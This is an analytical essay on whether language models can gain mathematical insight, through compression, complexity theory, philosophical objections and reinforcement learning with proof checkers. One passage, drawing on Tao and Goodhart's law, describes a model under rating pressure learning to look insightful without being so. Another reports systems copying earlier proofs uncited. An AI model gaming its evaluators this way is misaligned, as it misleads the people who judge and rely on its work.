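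The evidence that compression goes with ability is good but coarse. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reported that models' benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as they compress text better. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average loss, which measures compression, omits information about how a model will do on later tests, and that using the probabilities of individual tokens improves forecasts. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether compressing text produced the abilities or whether larger networks and more data improved both.

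### Mathematics as a hierarchy of abbreviations

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats mathematics itself as compression. It starts with how we write numbers. If the only symbol is one, writing a million takes a million marks. With added symbols for ten, a hundred and so on, it takes only a few, and the number of symbols needed grows very slowly as the numbers get larger. The paper argues that definitions and lemmas shorten proofs in the same way.

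To test this, they took Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, and calculated how long each entry would be if every term were replaced by its definition until only basic symbols remained. Each layer of definitions roughly doubles the expanded length, and the longest entry would have about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. As people write them, entries are typically 50 to 120 tokens long, whether they rest on ten layers of earlier definitions or 300.

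Most possible mathematics does not compress like this. Aksenov and colleagues proved that for arbitrary strings of symbols, where order matters and there is no pattern, a modest number of abbreviations shortens the text by at most a constant factor. Their more natural example is theorems which say that no choice of true and false values makes some long logical formula true. For a typical formula, complexity theorists believe that even the shortest proof is exponentially long, so no definition would spare a reader what is effectively a search through all the cases. On this account, human mathematics is the small part of all possible mathematics where definitions help. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that machines a billion times faster than people would have to keep to the same part, because they could not handle a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ steps either.

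Mathlib is weaker evidence for this than the measurements make it appear, because its contributors prefer short entries that other people can reuse, and the measurements partly reflect that editorial habit. But the compression argument badly needs a reason to expect that the regularities in mathematical text are the concepts, and this account gives one. There is also some direct support. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) reports that an algorithm that looks for repeated patterns in the structure of formal proofs tends to rediscover theorems that people had thought worth naming. The choice of what to compress matters a great deal, since earlier researchers compressed the formulas instead and found that the resulting definitions rarely interested mathematicians.

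Compression is also a poor guide to which ideas are valuable. Aksenov and colleagues consider rating a theorem by how long its proof is compared with its statement, but they show that a theorem hardly anyone would care about can score highly. The theorem "this system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols" is short even for some gigantic values of *k*, but its proof has to be enormous. Asvin G. objects more generally that the best concepts do more than shorten what people already know. When mathematicians rewrote questions about prime numbers in terms of the Riemann zeta function, they could ask where the function is zero, a question that would have been very hard even to state in terms of counting primes. He thinks the new questions matter more than the brevity.

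Learning by compression also doesn't guarantee that a model will write compactly. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measured how much turning repeated parts into lemmas could compress formal proofs. Mathlib had already achieved 73 per cent of the possible saving, and human-written research code 61 per cent. AI-written proofs had two to four times as much compression available as Mathlib's. Part of the difference comes from automatic proof commands, but in OpenAI's proofs that use none, the ratio is still 1.5.

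### Why a proof contains almost no information

There is a serious difficulty with all this. Take any statement that has a formal proof, and consider the following program. It goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first. It checks whether each one is a proof of the statement, and it prints the first one that is. The program needs only a proof checker, which can fit in a few hundred lines of code, and the statement itself. If *S* is the statement and *P* is the first proof the program finds, then

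*K*(*P* | *S*) ≤ *c*,

where the left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that prints *P* when given *S*, and *c* is a constant that does not depend on the theorem. Once you have the statement, the proof adds almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense. This holds for the Riemann hypothesis just as it does for the sum of two even numbers.

The program finds the shortest proof, which may not be the one people wrote. It can print theirs too if you use extra bits to specify its place in the list. But those bits only pick one correct proof out of many, and a badly written proof would need them just as much as an illuminating one.

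In practice the program would take too long to be useful. With 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this, because it measures a program's length, not its running time. But an insight saves running time. Someone who thinks of colouring the chessboard only has to count to 32 to learn the same fact as someone who tries two billion arrangements.

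Shannon's theory of information has the same limitation, because in it a fixed calculation can never add information to its input data. Yet mathematicians regularly learn from calculations. Asvin G. attributes this to their uncertainty about a conjecture rather than about the data. If checking a special case raises your confidence in a conjecture from 50 to 95 per cent, you have learned a lot, even though the answer followed from what you already knew. Only a reasoner that cannot instantly work out all the consequences of what it knows can learn this way.

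The compression argument fails in its purest form, the claim often made by its defenders that a perfect compressor of mathematical text would have to understand everything in it. With unlimited time, such a compressor could do without lemmas and concepts. It could store the axioms and a search program, and predict the next step of a proof by running the search.

### What changes when time is short

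Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, proposed a measure that takes running time into account. Algorithmic information, he argued, really measures randomness, since coin tosses have the most of it and nobody would call them organised. He wanted to capture how much work went into an object. Imagine a computer that runs a program typed at random. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that it prints *x* and stops, and let *Pₜ*(*x*) be the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* has logical depth of at least *t*, with *b* bits of confidence, if

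*Pₜ*(*x*) / *P*(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With *b* = 10, then, fast programs account for less than a thousandth of the ways in which *x* could have come about. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because a program that simply quotes it is fast and no other program is much shorter. The second million digits of π may well be deep, since the known short programs for them are slow, though nobody has proved that a fast one doesn't exist.

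A library of theorems seems to be deep in Bennett's sense, because a short program could generate it from the axioms, but only after a vast amount of computation. Bennett also showed that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result known as the "slow growth law". A model could therefore gain from reading mathematics, even though the theorems contain little information beyond the axioms, because the text records the results of centuries of work that the model doesn't have to repeat.

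Depth alone does not amount to insight, however, because insight also depends on whether the stored work helps with new problems. A table that lists the winner of every chess position with only a few pieces left takes enormous computation to produce, but someone who owns a copy may understand nothing about endgames.

Time-bounded complexity comes closer to this. *K*ᵗ(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps. In the earlier example of a ten-step proof, a hundred options at each step give 10²⁰ possible paths. If you know a lemma that lies exactly halfway, you can search separately for the five steps that lead to it and the five that follow. That makes at most 2 × 100⁵, or 20 billion, paths, which is five billion times fewer. With unlimited time, a program could search blindly, and including the lemma would not make it shorter. With a limit of 10¹⁵ steps, blind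 search takes too long, but a program that contains the lemma can finish.

A language model is always short of time in this sense, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It cannot run through 10²⁰ paths before predicting the next step of a proof, so to predict that step it has to have stored something that makes the step easy to find. The Kolmogorov difficulty therefore defeats the argument about ideal compressors but helps the argument about real ones, since limited computation is what makes concepts worth storing.

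Finzi and colleagues develop this into a theory. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, they take the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with it. The program's length measures the structure that an observer with limited time can learn, which they call epiplexity. The expected length of the encoded data measures what looks random to that observer. They tested the idea on rows of black and white cells, in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so each takes eight bits to specify, and they hardly differ by Kolmogorov's measure. But the results differed greatly when language models were trained to predict the rows 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the models soon had nothing left to learn, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule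 54 they kept improving, and the estimated amount of learned structure was large.

Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide. A model that had to predict the final row directly could not simulate every step, and Finzi and colleagues think it learned about these patterns and their collisions instead. A model that could write out the intermediate rows did worse at first. Above a certain amount of training computation it suddenly did better, probably because it had found the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly, and its estimated structure dropped sharply. More computation had made concepts such as these patterns unnecessary, much as Asvin G. suspected of machine mathematics. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual, and think that with natural data more computation will normally bring out more structure.

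A time limit also restricts what a model can learn from prediction. In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells, so the model had to infer them from the result. The computation needed to learn this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. When inferring something takes too much computation, it looks like noise to the predictor, which can't compress it. In mathematics, lemmas are often hard to find but easy to use. When a paper introduces a surprising lemma, a model may gain nothing from trying to anticipate it, but can gain a lot from applying it on the following pages and in other papers. So the argument explains much better how a model could learn ideas that people have already found than how it could find new ones.

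Even unlimited skill at prediction would not close this gap, because a predictor's target is whatever the text says next, right or wrong. Before 2026, a web page that announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost always gave a wrong one, and a perfect predictor would have produced something similar. This counts against the once common claim, recalled in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), that a perfect predictor would have to know all of mathematics because it would have to complete "5 + 4 =" correctly. Training that rewards correct answers changes the target, and a later section covers how much of a model's ability comes from such training.

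### Real training falls short

Even under a time limit, nobody knows how to find the best compressor, and there is no guarantee that training comes close. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) says a trained model has learned only "a shadow" of its data. The shadow's detail depends on the size of the network, the precision of its arithmetic and how well the training algorithm can pick out a faint signal. *The Scaling Hypothesis* concedes that networks learn superficial patterns first, because these are easiest to represent, and may never get past them if training is short.

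This is a good objection to the argument that a trained model must have an idea because the idea would shorten the code. It is a weaker objection to the claim that compression *could* produce understanding, because that doesn't require the best possible code. For example, our first model only had to learn that lines have two ends.

Training can take small networks past memorising. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured the complexity of networks that first memorise their examples and much later begin to solve new ones. Complexity rose during memorisation and fell when the networks generalised, as the compression argument predicts. But it fell only when training discouraged complicated solutions; otherwise it stayed high and the networks never generalised. Sean Goedecke discusses Gwern's argument that today's large models generalise worse than people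 because they have not yet made this transition in their core subjects. So we need experiments on a particular model to tell whether it has learned a particular idea.

### Most of the bits are about wording

A mathematician can begin an argument with "suppose", "assume" or "let us say", and a language model needs bits to encode each such choice. If a good model needs one bit per token to encode a proof of 1,000 tokens, the nine bits it saves by knowing a lemma are less than 1 per cent of the total. Finzi and colleagues estimated that learnable structure makes up only a tiny fraction of the information in every kind of data they measured, although web text had more than chess games or images. If nearly all the reward for compression comes from something other than the mathematics, one might expect models to imitate mathematical prose very well but learn little of the mathematics.

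But training responds to the errors that a model can still reduce. Once the model has learned how often authors write "suppose" and how often "assume", it can do little more to predict that choice, and it learns nothing further from those bits. Learning a new lemma would still reduce its error by nine bits each time the lemma is used. Small reductions can also matter out of proportion to their size. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem.

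Some of the bits that seem to be about wording also reflect choices about how to explain. A good textbook may give an example before the definition, or warn about a mistake that students often make. To predict when it will do so, a model has to learn something about what readers find difficult, which is relevant to the fifth ability, passing understanding to a reader. But pretraining rewards predicting bad exposition equally, so a model trained on both kinds may be able to explain well without doing so by default.

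The objection is stronger for rare ideas. The lemma about degrees appears in so many books that storing it soon saves more than the 2,000 bits it takes up. An idea that settles one step in each of three specialist papers saves only 27 bits, so a compressor would do better to leave it out. Such an idea is worth storing only if the model can describe it briefly using concepts it already has, just as an entry deep in Mathlib takes only a hundred tokens because it builds on many earlier definitions.

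## What are the main arguments that models cannot have insight, and do they hold?

Learning to compress text could give a model some of the ideas behind it, especially ideas that many authors use. Critics argue that text is the wrong material to learn from, that models can only rearrange what people have already thought, or that producing valid steps is not understanding. The 2026 proofs don't refute these arguments, because critics can accept that a proof is correct and still deny that the model understood anything.

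### Text without meaning

The best-known argument is that of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, meaning is a set of pairs, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, and to understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. They argue as follows:

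1. A model that only learns to predict text receives only form.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to learn that connection.
4. So the model cannot learn meaning.

They support the third premise with a story in the tradition of John Searle's Chinese room. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually poses as one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only answer with something like "Cool idea, great job!" because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It also can't help when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks.

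This argument is much harder to make about mathematics than about coconuts. Students can't look at √−2, so they learn what it means mostly by learning which inferences the symbol allows, and mathematical text is full of inferences. Gangloff describes how Gerhard Gentzen gave "and" two rules in 1935. One lets you conclude "*A* and *B*" from *A* and *B* separately, and the other lets you recover *A* from "*A* and *B*". If someone applies both rules correctly everywhere, it is hard to say what they have failed to grasp about "and".

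Inferentialism is the view that a sentence's meaning consists in its role in inference, and Robert Brandom is its leading defender. His version also counts the situations in which people properly use the sentence, so it requires some contact with the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) concludes that text-only models may fit a more extreme version, hyper-inferentialism, but not Brandom's. Contact with the world matters for "there are three apples" and much less for √−2, but it may still matter for some of what mathematicians know. For example, one of Thurston's ways of thinking about a derivative was as the speed at an instant, and a text-only model has no observations of motion to draw on.

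A more troubling objection to the inferentialist reply is that any finite collection of inferences fits many different roles. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, borrow Saul Kripke's example of "quus", a function that agrees with addition until the total exceeds some enormous number. A model that had learned quus would pass every test of addition we had tried so far. People learn from finitely many examples too, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture and rarely diverge, whereas models already go wrong in strange ways. This is a good reason not to trust a model's informal proof without reading it. The objection is weaker when Lean checks the proof, because the kernel applies the same definition of addition on every line and rejects a step that relies on a different one. Tanswell and Berg point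 out that a model may also mistranslate the theorem into formal language, but people can reduce that risk by reading the formal statement.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, have turned the octopus into a theorem. Let *M* now stand for what a speaker means, *U* for the words and *C* for the context. The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning, in bits, is

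H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even if you know the context, and the second is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. The larger the total, the less often anyone can recover the meaning from the words alone, however much text they have read. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out pronouns. If a sentence leaves four pronouns equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits, and by the theorem, no reader of that sentence alone can be right more than a quarter of the time.

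The more the context adds to the meaning of the words, the lower this ceiling is. If the words settle the meaning completely, the theorem imposes no limit. A builder who shouts "Slab!" leaves nearly everything to the context, while a textbook author states the definitions and assumptions because the readers are somewhere else. Cheng and Cotterell tested their theorem on artificial languages, Mandarin pronouns and colours. Nobody has measured how much context adds in mathematics this way, but it ought to be small. Research papers leave a lot unsaid, though much of what they omit is in other texts.

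Bender and Koller also restrict their claim to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a learner able to interpret programmers' tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, would have partial access to what a program means. Reinforcement learning with Lean gives a model something similar, because the reward depends on what happens when a checker runs the proof. Today's mathematical models therefore fall outside the argument as stated. A later result also contradicts one of the paper's examples, even for pure prediction. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, to continue "Three plus five equals", its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. In 2020 GPT-3, a larger model also trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

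### Old ideas in new combinations

A model might know perfectly well what mathematical terms mean and still never have an idea of its own. Gangloff develops this objection with more care than most:

1. Current models work largely by recombining, and searching through, moves they learned from existing mathematics.
2. Some important mathematics required a new kind of object, and not just a new combination of old ones.
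3. A search among candidates of a fixed kind never reaches a new kind, however long it runs.
4. So this mathematics is out of reach for current models in principle, and not merely slow.

By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula in radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on) solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved in radicals, but listing examples could not explain which. Évariste Galois, one of the examples here, assigned to each equation a group of permutations of its solutions, and showed that a property of this group determines whether the equation can be solved in radicals. By contrast, Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to propose candidates and a program to score them, look for kinds of object already defined in the problem, such as a large set with a certain property. Turing could not have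 begun that way, because he had to see a clerk's routine as something to define before anyone could score definitions of computation.

The third premise is true of a system like FunSearch, but it doesn't obviously apply to a language model that can output any text. Turing's paper is a string of text, and a model can assign a probability to any such string. A model may be very unlikely to write down a new and useful definition without guidance, but that is a matter of degree and doesn't put such definitions out of reach in principle. Gangloff also describes the first premise as a conjecture inferred from what models had produced so far.

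The word "recombine" also needs a definition. Every definition in Mathlib unfolds into the same few basic symbols, so at that level all of formal mathematics is recombination. At a higher level, Galois drew on permutations of solutions, which Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied some sixty years earlier. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics and used it to distinguish abstract dynamical systems that earlier methods could not. Gangloff treats this kind of borrowing as a separate source of new concepts and is cautiously optimistic that machines could do it.

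It seems more useful to ask what the solver added to what was already there. The chessboard puzzle doesn't mention colour, so someone who thinks of it unprompted has added something, though it is a small invention if they have seen colouring arguments before. Galois added far more, because nobody had used groups in this way, and mathematicians later used them to settle questions unrelated to equations. On this view, invention comes in degrees, and we can say what would count against the claim that models only recombine. A model would have to define, without a hint, an object that is missing from both the problem and the literature, and mathematicians would have to find it useful elsewhere. If someone would still call that recombination, no observation could refute their claim, and it would apply equally to Galois's work.

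Some of the evidence favours the sceptics. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems research problems whose solutions they had never put online. Four systems attempted the second batch of ten problems, and Tao reports that seven received at least one passing grade. But *Beyond Correctness* (2026) notes that the systems did better on problems resembling published results. In several cases they translated an earlier proof line by line, down to its notation, without citing it.

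Models don't always follow their sources so closely. Euclid's proofs are surely in the training data, yet *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* found that when models prove Euclid's propositions, the earlier results they cite are nearly twice as similar to those cited in other AI runs as to those cited in the human proofs. This is evidence against the models copying Euclid's proofs, but they could still be recombining material from their training data.

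A result from May 2026 shows how much recombination can achieve. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n*^(1+o(1)). *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this by using ideas from algebraic number theory to construct sets with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0. Few people would have looked to that field for an answer to a question about points in the plane. But the answer is still an arrangement of points, the kind of object the question was about, so Gangloff could accept the result without giving up the argument. Even if the argument is correct, the result shows that models can still do a great deal of good mathematics.

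### The look of a good answer

Tao calls generative AI "inherently ungrounded" because training rewards output that looks satisfactory, not the property that this appearance is supposed to indicate. His argument needs two further premises. The first is that output can appear to have a property it lacks, as exam answers sometimes do. The second is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Together, these claims suggest that a model under strong pressure to look insightful will find ways to do so without being insightful.

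Tao uses this to warn mathematicians about their own goals, and doesn't conclude that models can never understand. But the argument applies rather well to a model that learns from human ratings, because raters can reward only what they notice. Tanswell and Berg add that fluent writing makes errors harder to find. Referees rely on knowing where people usually go wrong, but a model can make a mistake in a routine line that no competent author would get wrong.

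This argument has a good answer when it comes to correctness, because a proof checker can supply the reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in Lean this way, an example Avigad discusses. The checker rejects a false step however confidently the model presents it. Rewarding correct proofs also indirectly rewards good ideas, because a model with limited computing time finds more proofs if it has ideas that shorten the search. But a brute-force proof gets the same reward, if the model has enough computing time to find one, and the model gets no extra reward for explaining why the theorem is true.

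The nearest thing so far to a Lean kernel for explanation is a measure of how well a proof is organised. *Studying proof data with proof theory* uses a compression measure and finds that AI-written proofs achieve 31 per cent of the possible saving from lemmas, compared with 73 per cent for Mathlib. Among proofs that don't call automatic proof commands, the figures are 55 and 86 per cent. A computer can calculate this measure without a human judge, so developers could reward models for scoring well on it. They already use related quantities, such as the size of a proof, as targets. But a well-organised proof can still leave its main idea unexplained, and a model rewarded for lemmas may produce lemmas that help nobody.

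A more direct method would reward the author of a proof when people who have read it can solve a new problem that needs the same idea. This measures roughly what we want, but it takes many readers and a lot of time. Another model could stand in for the readers, though an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

Tao calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification and expects models to improve at it. He also thinks authors can polish too much. When people write up a proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma usually marks the difficult places and tells readers where to slow down. A text without such signs may be easy to read but hard to learn from. So the argument from appearance is weak against a model's ability to find ideas, at least once a checker is involved, but much stronger against its ability to explain them, because no one has a reliable, easy way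 to reward good explanations.

### Steps without a plan

Perhaps a model can follow every step of a proof without seeing what the steps are for. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use this point in *Beyond World Models* to argue against a popular theory of understanding in AI. According to this theory, a system understands something if it has a world model, an internal representation that tracks the states of things and the rules by which they change. In a proof, the states are the statements established so far and the rules are those of logic.

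Their first example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose you had a complete, finite list of primes, and let *N* be their product plus 1. Dividing *N* by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that divides *N* is missing from the list. If you ask a system that only tracks steps why the conclusion holds, it can trace the steps back to *N*, but it can't give the reason for choosing *N*. The plan is to find a number that no prime on the list divides, and adding 1 to a common multiple of those primes gives you one.

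The gap is wider in a famous one-sentence proof by Don Zagier, which shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For the prime 13, three triples of positive whole numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) satisfy *x*² + 4*yz* = 13: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs up triples and leaves exactly one on its own, so the number of triples is odd. For 13, it pairs (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3). Swapping *y* and *z* gives a different pairing. Since the total is odd, this pairing must also leave at least one triple on its own, and that triple has *y* = *z*. Here it is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4·1·1 = 3² + 2².

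The rule for the first pairing has three cases. One of them sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x* + 2*z*, *z*, *y* − *x* − *z*) when *x* is less than *y* − *z*. Anyone who knows some algebra can check that the rule works, but almost no one can see where it came from. Mathematicians later found a picture that explains it, in which *x*² + 4*yz* is the area of a square with four equal rectangles around it, like the sails of a windmill. Zagier's rule keeps the outline of this shape and changes the square in the middle. For example, a 3×3 square with one extra cell at the end of each side has the same outline as a single cell with four sails of three cells each.

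Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, hold that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan. Avigad had earlier given a similar account, in which someone who understands a proof can pick out its key points, explain why its steps are natural and give an overview. Gupta and Pruthi rightly argue that a system could verify every step of Zagier's proof without being able to do any of this.

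Their conclusion, however, is about the theory, and they say explicitly that they do not claim models cannot understand. That claim would need another premise, that models only track valid steps, and their examples do not support that premise. They consider the reply that a world model's states could include plans and other abstract ideas, and object that a theory that can accommodate anything explains nothing. This is a fair objection to the theory, but researchers can still investigate whether a particular model represents the plan of a particular proof.

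Another of their examples supports the opposing view. Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. If you feed it 641 and ask why a certain domino never falls, you can answer that none of its neighbours fell. A better answer is that 641 is prime. Both answers are true. Similarly, a complete account of how a model computes each token wouldn't show that the model has no plan, because the account might be like the answer about neighbouring dominoes, which is true but leaves out the better explanation.

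Tanswell and Berg consider a version that does concern models. It builds on *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, where Hamami and Morris (2019) argue that a proof inherits its plan from the person who produced it. According to this version, a model that writes "we need to show" reports no intention and no earlier activity, so it imitates a proof without proving anything. Tanswell and Berg are sympathetic but worry that this changes the standard so that no AI could ever do mathematics. The argument is also hard to reconcile with how models now work. The copies of Claude that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem used a shared map of statements to decide what to prove next. Whether or not they had intentions, the map came before the proofs and guided them, which is much of what a plan does.

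Moradifam observes that writing one token after another favours local coherence and doesn't guarantee a consistent argument over a long proof, though people also have limited memory and rely on notes and abstractions. There is slight evidence that models respond to order as Poincaré's readers do. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) found in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* that language models prefer proofs in a natural order to logically equivalent rearrangements. But a model could acquire this preference just by reading many proofs in the usual order. A better test would be whether it can adapt a proof's plan. For example, Euclid's idea also shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, if you multiply the listed primes of this kind together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. Someone who had only checked the steps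 of the original proof would have no reason to make that change.

### What a transformer can compute

Complexity theorists have proved limits on what language models can do. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps, and stores its internal numbers with limited precision, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute using simple logical operations and majority votes, with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer.

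Suppose someone swaps two of five cups, then another two, and so on a thousand times. You would follow the swaps in order to find where each cup ends up. Complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can find the final positions for lists of swaps of every length. A model that writes a chain of thought can, by writing down the positions after each swap and continuing from there. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that if the chain may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

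These theorems limit what models can do when they answer instantly, but they have little to do with insight. People can't follow a thousand swaps at a glance either. The theorems also concern what some choice of weights could compute, not what training will find. And insight often makes a long computation unnecessary. For example, five cups can't all be back where they started after 1,001 swaps, because each swap changes the number of pairs in the wrong order by an odd amount. After an odd number of swaps, the number of such pairs is odd, so it can't be zero. This argument only requires checking whether the number of swaps is odd, which is well within TC⁰. Conversely, a long chain of thought gives a model enough steps for many exhaustive searches, which require no insight.

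### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that no machine could match a human mathematician. Their argument relies on a theorem of Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, a true statement *G* that *F* cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose said that a mathematician can see that *G* is true, so the mathematician's mind is not equivalent to *F*. Since *F* could be any such system, they concluded that the mind is not equivalent to any machine.

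The standard reply is that Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can usually prove that much itself. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. Nobody has shown that people could know this about a system complicated enough to prove everything a mathematician can. Good mathematicians have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of logic, and Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction in them.

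The argument also assumes that a machine's output is a list of theorems from one consistent system. A language model makes mistakes, corrects some of them, and can consider new axioms, much as people do. Turing made this point in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that theorems like Gödel's show that an infallible machine could not be intelligent, but do not limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

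## Are models that prove theorems still products of text prediction?

Many of the sceptical arguments concern models that only predict text. The models that prove theorems have had further training, and on hard problems they usually run inside a larger system that searches for proofs and checks them. The ideas in their proofs may come from pretraining, and therefore from what people wrote. But if later training or search supplies them, a model could have ideas that its pretraining text never contained.

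### Rewarding what works

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model samples a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this automatic checking as one reason the method became central to reasoning models.

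A common version of the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its score is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to this score, including tokens that contributed nothing. The effect on those tokens averages out only over many samples.

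Training on rewards alone can pull a model far away from the language it learned, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The penalty is β times the average of log(new probability / old probability) over what the model now writes. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of an attempt *y* with reward *r*(*y*) would be

*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*y*) = *p*ₒₗᵈ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

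where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose a problem has a single acceptable proof, the model writes it with probability 1 in 10⁹, and β is 0.05. The factor for a success is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the factor for a failure is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives the proof a weight of 0.485 and all the failures together a weight of almost exactly 1. The proof's new probability is therefore 0.485/1.485, or about one in three.

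The formula still contains the old probabilities, so an ideally trained model is a text predictor reweighted by a checker. Two proofs that both pass keep their old ratio of probabilities, so if the model was a hundred times more likely to write a clumsy proof than an illuminating one, it still is. As the penalty weight β approaches 0, the formula gives the old model's distribution restricted to successful attempts. Many recent training methods leave out the penalty altogether, but in practice they tend to settle on a few of the successful solutions instead of preserving the old ratios.

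### The proof has to turn up first

The formula describes where perfect training would end, but the algorithm learns only from attempts that the model samples. A proof with probability 1 in 10⁹ takes a billion attempts to appear, on average. With eight attempts, the chance of seeing it is about eight in a billion. Usually, all eight fail. The mean reward is then 0 and every score is 0, so, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the model learns nothing from the reward about that problem. Developers therefore choose problems that the model already solves some of the time. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a system that used Lean's compiler as its checker, trained only on theorems that the model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts.

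A model can get round this by practising on easier problems. Suppose the unlikely proof has nine steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1/10, which gives the 10⁻⁹. If practice raises the probability for each step to 1/2, the model will get the whole proof right with probability 1/512, or about once in 500 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities this way, by improving steps the model can already do until it can complete long chains of them.

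Getting better at individual steps may not be enough, though. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a model that had learned to apply three artificial functions in a row but could solve only about 5 per cent of chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised its success rate to 14.8 per cent. The same amount of training on chains of three instead raised it to 42.6 per cent, so the model also had to practise combining the steps.

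### Does this training create abilities or bring out existing ones?

Researchers have mostly studied this by counting the problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, a measure called pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@*k* with *k* in the hundreds measures how many problems it can solve at all. If reinforcement learning only makes a base model more reliable, the base model's pass@*k* should catch up with the trained model's as *k* grows.

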